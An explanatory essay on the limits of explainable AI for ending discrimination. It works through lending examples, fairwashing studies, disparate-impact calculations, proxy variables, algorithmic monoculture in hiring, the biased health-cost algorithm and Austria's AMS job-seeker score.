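# Why explaining an AI system does not by itself end discrimination or prevent misuse

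## What an explanation provides and what ending a harm requires

Explainable AI is a field of research into ways to show people how an AI system turned an input into an output. The field exists because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to understand. A large neural network, for example, computes its result from millions of numbers, none of which is recognizable as a reason. Banks, hospitals, employers and governments still use such systems in decisions about people. Many researchers and lawmakers expect explanations to help end unfair decisions by exposing them, and some hope explanations will also help expose and stop people who use AI to do harm.

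A hypothetical lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and four points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with 50 points or more. A woman who earns €30,000 and has held her job for three years scores 30 + 12 = 42. The lender refuses her and gives her a true and complete explanation, which is the whole formula with her own figures filled in.

The explanation does help her. If the lender recorded three years when she has worked five, she can prove the mistake and get the loan, since 30 + 20 = 50. If the figures are right, she knows that two more years in the job, or €8,000 more a year, would be enough.

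But she is still refused, and the formula hasn't changed, so the next applicant with 42 points will be refused too. Suppose that the women who apply have, on average, spent less time in their current jobs than the men, because more of them took breaks to raise children. The formula then gives women fewer points for job tenure on average, whether or not tenure does much to predict repayment. Her letter doesn't show this, because it concerns one person and the pattern appears only across many. Someone has to compare applicants to find the pattern, and change the formula to end it.

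### The forms an explanation can take

Surveys such as Baker and Xiang's *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) and Popoola and Sheppard's *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sort explanation methods in several ways. Most of the methods take one of five forms.

- An interpretable model is simple enough that its own formula serves as the explanation, like the lender's points or a short decision tree.
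- Post-hoc factor weights come from a separate method that runs after a complex model has decided and estimates how far each factor pushed the result up or down. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods of this kind.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision: "you would have been approved if you had earned €8,000 more".
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, which may leave out things that affected the answer.
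- Researchers can also study a model's internals, for instance by measuring how strongly a neural network's output responds to a concept that they have defined with examples.

### Discrimination and misuse

In everyday speech, discrimination usually means disliking a group and treating its members badly, but the law defines it more exactly. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. If the lender took ten points off every woman's score, it would discriminate directly, and anyone who read the formula would see the deduction.

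Disparate impact (in EU law, indirect discrimination) means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. The lender's points for job tenure might be an example, but a reader can't tell from the formula alone. The reader would also need to know how many women and men the rule shuts out and how well tenure predicts repayment.

Misuse is the use of a working AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster might ask a language model for a polite letter in the style of a bank and get a good one. An accurate explanation of how the model chose its wording would only describe how it wrote the letter. The model has worked correctly, and the harm lies in what the fraudster plans to do with the letter.

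### From explanation to remedy

For an explanation to end a harm, five things have to hold:

1. The explanation is true.
2. It shows the harm.
3. Someone who is able to act sees it.
4. That person wants to act.
5. An effective change exists.

Whether explanations are true is a large research problem in its own right. Even if engineers solve it, as they have at the invented lender, the other four conditions may still not be met. The applicant's letter does not show the burden on women, and the applicant who reads it cannot change the formula. The lender's credit manager can, but he may prefer not to if the tenure points make money. If he does drop them, a permitted factor he uses instead may carry much the same information about sex.

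Applicants may also be unable to make the change an explanation recommends. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of a counterfactual that prescribes a $15,000 increase in income. This advice may be mathematically correct but impossible to follow for an applicant who faces structural economic barriers.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, point out that a person who asks for a fair system may want to know whether it is fair, and may also want it to be fair. They call the knowledge "epistemic" satisfaction and the fairness itself "substantial" satisfaction. An explanation can help people know whether a system meets a goal, whatever that goal is, but how much it helps achieve the goal varies from case to case.

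Explaining a system sometimes contributes a great deal to what people want. A doctor who wants to keep her own judgement when she works with a system's recommendations can do so by understanding them, because that lets her accept or reject them more freely. But a regulator who learns that a system violates ethical standards has not made it comply. Langer and colleagues argue that people can then start to find and repair the faults. Fairness in lending looks much more like the regulator's case than the doctor's.

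Occasionally people learn how a system works, object to it, and get its decisions reversed. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman recalls the students in England who learned in 2020 that a simple formula had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They protested in cities around the country, and the government abandoned the grades within days. The formula's simplicity surely helped, since anyone could understand the complaint. But it also took many people with the same grievance at the same time, and a government that could reverse the decision at once. Few people who are refused loans are in that position. Newman concludes that users should not have to judge whether a system's workings are acceptable, or force changes when they are not. She wants to rely on independent audits and liability rules instead.

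She also reports that a 2020 study of 20 organisations using explainable AI found that most used it internally, as a check for their own engineers. Engineers are the right audience for repairs, in so far as they have the power to make them, but this use meant that explanations were least available to the people with most reason to complain.

### The case for explanation, and a review of it

Baker and Xiang make the advocates' most ambitious case for explainability. They conclude that it is "an essential foundation for every pillar" of responsible AI, and that developers can use it to ensure fairness as well as robustness, privacy and security. Their reasoning is that people have to assess a system before they can improve it, and that explanation makes the assessment possible.

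A comparison of results may show that women get fewer loans without showing why, and the right repair depends on the cause. If the model gives weight to an irrelevant factor, the developer should remove it; if the training data contain too few women, she should collect more data about women. A refused applicant also needs an explanation, because she can hardly contest reasons that nobody has given her. Explanation is therefore helpful, and in some cases indispensable, but this does not show that it ensures an end to discrimination.

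For a long time, there was little evidence for a connection between explanation and fairer systems. Langer and colleagues listed 34 publications that made the connection, and 31 of them did not test it empirically.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined claims about explanation and fairness. They started from 1,003 records, kept 122 that made such claims explicitly, and followed citations until they had 175 articles, in which they found seven recurring claims. Their search ran to September 2022, so the review mostly concerns factor weights and counterfactuals for prediction models and has little to do with today's language models.

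| What explanation supposedly does | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Helps to achieve fairness in general | Definitions of fairness conflict, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
| Lets people report whether a model meets a formal fairness standard | A low weight on sex or race does not guarantee equal results |
| Lets people find the sources of unfairness | The search needs a definition of unfairness first, and many methods assume a narrow one |
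| Lets people reduce unfairness | Removing information about groups can make results worse for a minority |
| Informs people's judgement of fairness | The provider chooses what to show, and an auditor of results may not need an explanation |
| Makes people see a system as fairer | Perceptions can improve while the system stays unfair |
| Lets people apply their own idea of fairness | Common methods give them few useful cues, and people often follow bad advice or reject good advice |

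The objection about low weights is the most damaging because so many articles assumed the opposite. They used SHAP or LIME to check how much a model relied on race or sex and took a low weight as a sign of fairness. Deck and colleagues reply that a low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal results across groups. Other factors may carry the same information, and the groups may differ in how often the predicted event occurs.

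A model that relies on a protected attribute is not always unfair. In the paper's example of college admissions, richer applicants can pay for test training and retake the exam, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may treat people more fairly. Similarly, the vocabulary of hate speech changes with the group under attack, so a detector that ignores the target can work worse for some of the people it should protect. An engineer who read the factor weights and deleted the protected attribute could therefore increase the harm, even if the explanation was accurate.

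A good explanation of an unfair system should lower people's opinion of it, so a drop in perceived fairness can mean that the explanation worked. In one study in the review, respondents who came to understand a biased distribution thought it less fair. Deck and colleagues want perceptions to match the system, not simply to be high. They regard explanation as one tool among many, and ask anyone who claims it has a fairness benefit to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who gains.

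### Fairwashing

All of this assumes an honest explanation. Researchers use the word fairwashing for false or selective explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. That is a separate problem, because its remedy is a true and complete explanation, which the refused applicant already has.

In the crudest case, the explanation is false. In a 2020 experiment that Popoola and Sheppard describe, Slack and colleagues paired a biased model with a detector that recognised the artificial test inputs used by the explanation tools SHAP and LIME. A harmless substitute model answered those inputs, so the explanations looked fair while the biased model went on deciding real cases. Huang and Hooker report a related result for insurance pricing. They could alter a model so that the standard plots made it appear neutral on a driver's age, while its predictions for real customers barely changed.

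A lender can hide discrimination without saying anything false, by choosing which true explanations to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman who is refused a loan. The lender truthfully tells her that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work, but does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man and nothing else had changed.

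A provider who manipulates explanations is hard to catch. In one demonstration by Hinns and colleagues, the provider claims to choose the counterfactual explanations with the fewest changes, but secretly avoids any that alter sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code and checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Among 100 cases, eight revealed the manipulation. The search for counterfactuals also involves chance. When the researchers paired runs that could alter every factor with runs that had to leave the sensitive ones alone, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average in 25 of 100 pairs, so an unusual-looking explanation proves little about intent.

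Irrelevant detail can also make people more likely to agree with a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions alongside varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. Those who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. Ratings of the model's overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups, though people who saw the least detail rated it as less fair on race. None of the displays included the model's rule, and no participant worked it out.

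As of 2026, nobody has a general method for ruling out fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc method that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. Like the trick with the substitute model, their proof sketch uses a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on whatever inputs the explainer sends. The explainer therefore produces the same explanations for this model as for a fair one.

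The construction works only if the explainer's inputs differ from real applications, so an auditor who looks at decisions about actual customers, as Huang and Hooker recommend, can still find the unequal results. Inspecting the model and its training data directly also gives stronger assurance, and a lender who uses an interpretable model and publishes it makes fairwashing much harder.

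## How neutral reasons add up to unequal results

A lender can publish its whole formula and still approve far fewer people in one group than in another. A short calculation shows why.

Let f be the rule. It takes an applicant's factors X, such as income and job tenure, and gives 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The average of f over a group is the share of that group the lender approves, so the gap between two groups is

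E[f(X) | group A] − E[f(X) | group B],

where E means the average. Summing over every possible combination of factors x gives the same gap in a longer form:

Σ f(x) × (share of group A with factors x − share of group B with factors x).

Even the best explanation describes only f. The shares in the brackets depend on who applies. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas likewise point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that we can determine a model's disparate impact only on a particular set of people.

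### One rule in two towns

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least €30,000 a year. 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 700 from group A and 400 from group B earn enough. The other 900 applicants all get the same letter, which gives an income below €30,000 as the only reason. Every letter is true and complete, yet the lender has approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B.

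Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.57. US regulators of employment discrimination look for ratios below 0.8, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gap must also be too large to attribute to chance, which on the standard test means a z-score of at least 1.96. Northam's is about 13.5. Regulators wrote the guideline for hiring, but it is a useful benchmark for loans too. A low ratio does not prove that the lender broke the law, since the lender may be able to justify the income line.

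In Southam, the same lender applies the same income cutoff to another 2,000 people, and 560 in group A and 550 in group B earn enough. The ratio is 0.98. Refused applicants in Southam and Northam get identical letters.

A gap like this is easy to miss in real hiring data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model then recommended the applicants who played like the employer's current staff. The games contained no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Across about four million applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio between those rates is 0.90, well above the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires.

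But people apply for particular jobs, and the US guidance calls for checking each job separately. When the researchers did this, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants.

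### The rule nobody has tried

Suppose the lender could look at people's record of paying rent as well as their income. In Northam, a rule using both would approve 650 people in group A and 560 in group B. One borrower in ten would default, the same rate as under the income line.

| Rule and town | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income line, Southam | 560 | 550 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
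| Income line, Northam | 700 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Income and rent record, Northam | 650 | 560 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

With the rent rule, the lender would make 110 more loans at the same default rate and close most of the gap. But someone could study the income line at length without learning that the rent rule exists, because a counterfactual explanation changes the applicant's details while keeping the rule fixed. Finding the rent rule requires building other models and testing them on the same applicants.

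In US law, the result of such a search is called a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same business purpose with less disparate impact. In a typical disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows the gap in outcomes, and the company then tries to justify its practice. Even if the company succeeds, the plaintiff can win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists, because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. If a model is wrong about two people out of ten, for example, there are 45 possible pairs it could be wrong about. Some models spread their mistakes more evenly between groups than others, but a developer who compares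 models only on accuracy will pick among equally accurate ones more or less by accident. Black and colleagues want the law to make companies search for less discriminatory models before deploying one, since plaintiffs rarely have the data or the money to do the search themselves.

Laufer and colleagues tried a very simple search for models with a smaller gap between groups. They retrained the same kind of model 100 times on random resamples of the data, kept the version with the smallest gap, and tested it on new people. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, this cut the gap for decision trees by 4.5 percentage points on average, with no significant loss of usefulness. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap fell by only about one point, but the models became slightly more useful. With logistic regression, a simpler method, usefulness fell.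 On a smaller dataset of German loan applicants, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

Closing the gap can make a model less accurate. Suppose 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants would repay and 600 of group B's 1,000 would. A perfect model approves exactly these 1,400 people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To close the gap without making a bad loan, the lender would have to turn away 200 applicants from group A who would repay, and would still approve 1,200 of the 1,400, or 86%. Laufer and colleagues prove that a trade-off of this kind applies only above a certain level of performance, which they think few real models reach. Below that level, some other rule is at least as useful as the model and has no gap.

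But that rule may be impossible to learn from a company's data. A court also cannot accept a model just because it does better on past records. Suppose a rule memorised which past borrowers repaid and approved every recent applicant. It would score perfectly for accuracy on the old records and for equality on the new ones, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

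Black and colleagues describe a real search for alternative models at the American online lender Upstart. The company voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's input factors, adjusted the training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. By its standard, these performed as well as the original, because the differences fell within the uncertainty of Upstart's own performance measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and the process ended in an impasse after nearly two years. The two sides disagreed about what counts as equal performance, and a better explanation of the original model would hardly have settled that.

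Explanation can shorten a developer's search by showing her where to start. In a points formula, each factor contributes its points per unit times the difference between two groups' averages for that factor, and these contributions add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. At the lender that scored income and job tenure, if women average two years less tenure and €3,000 less income than men, tenure accounts for eight points of the gap (four per year) and income for three, so the developer should look at tenure first. She needs both the formula and the group averages for this calculation.

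### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The most obvious way to repair a discriminatory model is to delete race or sex from its data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use a hypothetical model of interest rates to show what goes wrong. With some numbers added, it works like this:

1. Prejudiced clerks set each interest rate as a base rate, minus an amount for salary, minus an amount for race. Race counts as +1 for white applicants and −1 for others, so at the same salary a non-white applicant pays two percentage points more.
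2. A developer trains a model to imitate the clerks. If the data include race, the model reproduces their rule, and anyone who reads it can see the surcharge.
3. The law forbids the use of race, so she deletes that column and trains the model again. The old interest rates still include the surcharge, and the training procedure gives weight to whatever remaining factor helps predict it.
4. Postcode helps, because people of different races tend to live in different areas. The model now subtracts r × postcode, where r is the correlation between postcode and race and the postcode is a standardised measure of the area's wealth.

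If r is 0.6 and the two groups are the same size, the average gap in interest rates is 2 × 0.6², or 0.72 percentage points. If r is 0.9, the gap is 1.62 points. Deleting race makes the gap smaller, but it also shifts part of the surcharge to white people in poor areas. An accurate explanation of the new model lists salary and postcode, with a weight of 0.6 on postcode. That weight would look the same if postcode really did predict repayment.

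A lender could also delete postcode, which is a strong proxy. Weak proxies are harder to deal with because they add up. Suppose each of a set of yes-or-no facts about a person indicates the right group 60% of the time, independently of the others. One such fact is barely better than a coin toss, but the majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. *The Racist Algorithm?* (Chander, 2017) cites a study that predicted traits from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. It distinguished African Americans from white Americans correctly in 95% of cases and men from women in 93%. Hardly any of those pages would look suspicious in a list of factors, and an explanation that spread the weight over hundreds of them would give a reader little to object to.

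Some proxies are legitimate. In Northam, 64% of the people above the income line belong to group A and 67% of those below it belong to group B, so income is a proxy for group membership. But income also affects whether someone can repay a loan, and a lender that ignored it would make loans that ruin some borrowers. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people. The choice of department was associated with sex, but the admission process was considered lawful.

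A model should therefore give each factor only the weight it deserves for its own sake. Grabowicz and colleagues propose a method that leaves race in the data during training so that the model can attribute the clerks' surcharge to race, though this may seem odd at first. The developer then removes the influence of race and keeps the other factors at the same weights. In the example, postcode had no weight of its own, so it gets none. The researchers used SHAP to measure whether weight had shifted onto other factors. Explanation is useful here, but it requires comparing two models, and the developer has to know people's race.

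The method also assumes that the other factors' weights were already fair. It would leave Northam's income line unchanged, because that rule never used group membership and was not learned from prejudiced clerks.

### Opening the results instead of the formula

In a review of Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*, a book about the secrecy of the algorithms that companies use, the law professor Chander worried that readers would conclude that companies should publish their algorithms. He thinks deliberate prejudice in code is rare, because a programmer would have to write it down explicitly, colleagues would probably read it, and it would be devastating evidence in a trial. Discrimination more often enters through data about a world that already discriminates. Chander therefore asks for "a transparency of inputs and results" and considers transparency of design the wrong goal.

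He gives several reasons why publishing a design achieves little. People can use it to game the system, and it may expose trade secrets. It may be too complicated even for the engineers who built it to follow, and people who understand it may still have no choice about submitting to the system. The most important objection here is that a neutral-looking formula can help its owner's defence. The lender in Northam could answer every complaint by pointing out that the income line applies to everyone. *Algorithms Are Running Foul of Anti-Discrimination Law*, a BRINK News article by University of Virginia professors Tom Nachbar and David Evans, similarly warns that an interpretable model may appear to have no discriminatory intent and still discriminate, because someone chose the training data and defined the factors.

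Chander is right in the case of Northam. A table of four numbers, the approvals and refusals for each of the two groups, shows the gap, and compiling it doesn't require the formula. The pymetrics study also supports him, because the researchers found the failing positions by counting recommendations.

The same study shows how results can mislead. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had published selection rates pooled over all employers, and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. The rates were correct, but they described the vendor as a whole, while the law applies to each job. Measuring unequal results also requires data on applicants' race, which about 60% had not reported. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they probably underestimate the problem.

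Equal results can also hide direct discrimination. Suppose that in a third town women score ten points higher than men on the lender's formula, and the lender subtracts ten points from every woman's score. Men and women are then approved at the same rate, so the ratio is 1.0. Only someone who reads the formula, or tests it with pairs of applicants who differ only in sex, will find the deduction.

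Chander's own test is whether a group gets statistically worse results "given their relevant characteristics", so somebody has to decide which characteristics are relevant. If income is relevant, the gap in Northam disappears, because everyone with the same income gets the same answer. Deciding whether income is relevant requires evidence, beyond the results and the formula, of how well income predicts repayment and whether something like the rent rule would work equally well.

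I therefore think Chander is right about where to look first, but his argument does not justify ignoring an algorithm's design. He himself makes an exception for governments, which he thinks should generally let people review an algorithm that is crucial to a decision about them.

### One model at many employers

A person can also lose out because many companies decide in the same way. An explanation from any one company reveals even less about this problem than about gaps between groups within that company.

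If ten employers each reject half of their applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they all use the same model, it is 1 in 2, though each rejection letter may still be accurate. When 1,024 people apply to all ten employers, 5,120 applications are accepted either way. With independent decisions, all but one of the applicants, on average, get at least one acceptance. With the shared model, 512 people get ten each and the rest get none.

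Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that, even when nothing goes wrong, a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of firms' decisions while being more accurate for each firm on its own. Firms that assess candidates separately make different mistakes, so one firm can pick up a good candidate whom another has misjudged, but a shared assessment removes that second chance.

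*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for individuals getting the same bad outcome from every decision-maker. In its experiments, training models on the same data reliably increased homogenization, usually with larger effects on individuals than on groups. Results were mixed for models adapted from a common foundation model, and depended on how developers adapted it. Organisations commonly share systems because few can build their own. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening service.

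Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to measure the effect on real applicants. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation, again more than chance would produce. This is probably because applicants could play the games only once in 330 days, so every model used much the same record of them.

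For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs and countries differed, but it suggests that ordinary hiring does not reject the same people so consistently.

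When researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the pymetrics models, even the least successful applicant passed 52. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the alarm about exclusion is mostly misplaced. The 1-in-1,024 calculation assumes that anyone above a fixed line gets in, so the number of places increases when employers disagree. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the employers share a model, because once the top candidate takes one job, the next employer moves down the list. They see little value in passing a screening if no job follows. They add that a shared model may make discrimination easier to detect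 and correct, since there is only one ranking to examine.

This reply is strong on how many people are jobless but weaker on which people are. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available model ranks some group at the bottom, a single shared model is certain to shut one group out, while a mixture of models might not. The number of loans is also less fixed than the number of jobs, because a bank that turns one applicant down need not lend to another instead.

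### Different language models, similar mistakes

Having employers use different language models instead of sharing one may reduce the problem less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

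The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when 20 employers each picked a language model at random, around 20% got none. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job, since every employer advertised the same one. In a further simulation with a fixed number of jobs, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from.

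In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models pairs of realistic but invented candidates and asked which one to call for interview. They varied the names and graduation dates to suggest race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. Ten coin tosses would produce that result about 1% of the time. The raw models, trained only to predict text, produced it 5.6% of the time. That rose to 17.3% after post-training, the later stage that turns such a model into a useful assistant.

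Most of this increase in agreement had a legitimate cause, since the post-trained models had become better at recognising qualifications. But in eight cases out of ten, they had also become less likely to choose older candidates. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger. One employer's explanation of its model might reveal a bias towards younger candidates, but it would not reveal that another employer's model, bought from a different supplier, had the same bias.

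Measurements from other tasks also mostly show strong correlations between models, with one clear exception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an average of 0.83 for the errors of 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities, or about 0.65 when extreme items are given less weight, though mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the models deviated in nearly the same pattern across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Buying from different companies can evidently give an employer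 more variety, but doesn't guarantee it.

An employer cannot easily check whether its model shares other firms' biases, because it sees only its own applicants and its own model. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised audits that measure how much firms' biases overlap. Kim and colleagues note that some laws, such as New York City's, already require audits of hiring algorithms, but that studies covering several firms are still rare.

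## Wrong targets and biased records: health care costs and Austria's job-seeker score

A model's target, the quantity its developer trains it to predict, often stands in for something that nobody has recorded. A hospital might use patients' bills to estimate how sick they are, and an employment agency might use the dates on which people started and lost jobs to estimate who needs help. The model can predict the bills or dates well, and the explanation of every prediction can be accurate, while the people who use it treat the predictions as measures of sickness or need.

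Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One lives near a clinic, sees her specialists every month and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other works shifts an hour away from the nearest doctor, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts next year's costs will correctly give the first patient the higher score. The explanation that she has more visits and prescriptions will also be true. But if the hospital offers extra nursing to patients with high scores, it will go to the patient who already gets more care.

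### An algorithm that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this problem in a widely used commercial algorithm. US health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The algorithm used insurance claims, diagnoses and medications to predict what each patient would cost, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

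The score predicted costs similarly for both groups, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the 3% line, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when they are insured, and some Black patients have good reasons to distrust the medical system.

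The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the line with the sickest Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that only compared selection rates could easily have missed the problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those selected for the programme. The researchers found the gap only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health. That measure was not part of the scores or of any account of how the algorithm calculated them.

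Changing the target greatly reduced the bias. The researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. A target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

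The new target is much closer to the programme's purpose, but it is still imperfect. A chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see doctors will look healthier than they are.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, as soon as the study came out and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was not discriminatory. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, published in 2021, Obermeyer and other researchers ask organisations that use such systems to write down what an algorithm ought to predict, then what it does predict, and to check whether the difference hurts any group. Documentation that names the target is therefore useful, and an explanation of one patient's score would normally leave the target out.

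### A score for job seekers

In Austria, the public could read a formula, and the argument about whom it harmed went on anyway. The country's public employment service, AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. Unemployment had risen while the agency's budget stagnated, and it wanted to spend its money where it thought the money would achieve most. The system became known as AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". It had three groups:

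- **High chances:** a probability above 66% of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, not counting subsidised jobs. AMS planned to give these people little support, because it expected them to find work anyway.
- **Low chances:** a probability below 25% of working at least 180 days in the next two years. AMS planned to send these people to outside organisations for cheaper counselling.
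- **Medium chances:** everyone else. This group would get most of the expensive training and job subsidies.

PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, reports from the later court case that people in the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

Synthesis Forschung, the company that built the system, published an example of its calculations in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018). The example is a logistic regression, a standard method for turning a sum of weights into a probability. It gives the chance that a person who has just registered and has complete records for the previous four years will meet the seven-month criterion.

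| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30–49; 50 or over | −0.13; −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country; of a non-EU country | +0.16; −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school; higher secondary school or university | +0.28; +0.01 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Regional labour market of type 2; 3; 4; 5 | −0.34; −0.18; −0.83; −0.82 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
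| Production job | +0.17 |
| Employed less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Registered as unemployed in one; two; three or four of those years | +0.65; +1.19; +1.98 |
| At least one registration of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier support: supportive measure; training; subsidised job | −0.57; −0.21; −0.43 |

To get a score, a reader adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose an Austrian man under 30 left school at the minimum age, works in services and lives in a type 1 region. He has worked steadily apart from one short period of unemployment. His sum is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which gives a probability of 68% and puts him in the high group.

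A woman with the same record has a sum of 0.61 and a probability of 65%, so she goes into the medium group. If she has care duties, her sum falls to 0.46 and her probability to 61%. A man's probability stays at 68% if he has care duties, because the formula counts them only for women. The head of AMS justified this by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects in the data.

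Anyone can do this arithmetic, so the formula is a good example of an interpretable model, but some of its weights are easy to misread. A history of repeated unemployment raises the score a lot, presumably because many people with such a history do seasonal work in hotels or construction and get their jobs back every year. In Salzburg, 51% of the people with full records fell into the high group at the start of their registration, compared with 32% nationally.

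### What a weight of −0.14 did

The deduction of 0.14 caused an outcry. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, pointed out that the algorithm was more likely to put a woman in a lower group than a man with the same experience and qualifications. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told him that the procedure probably broke the EU's main directive against sex discrimination at work.

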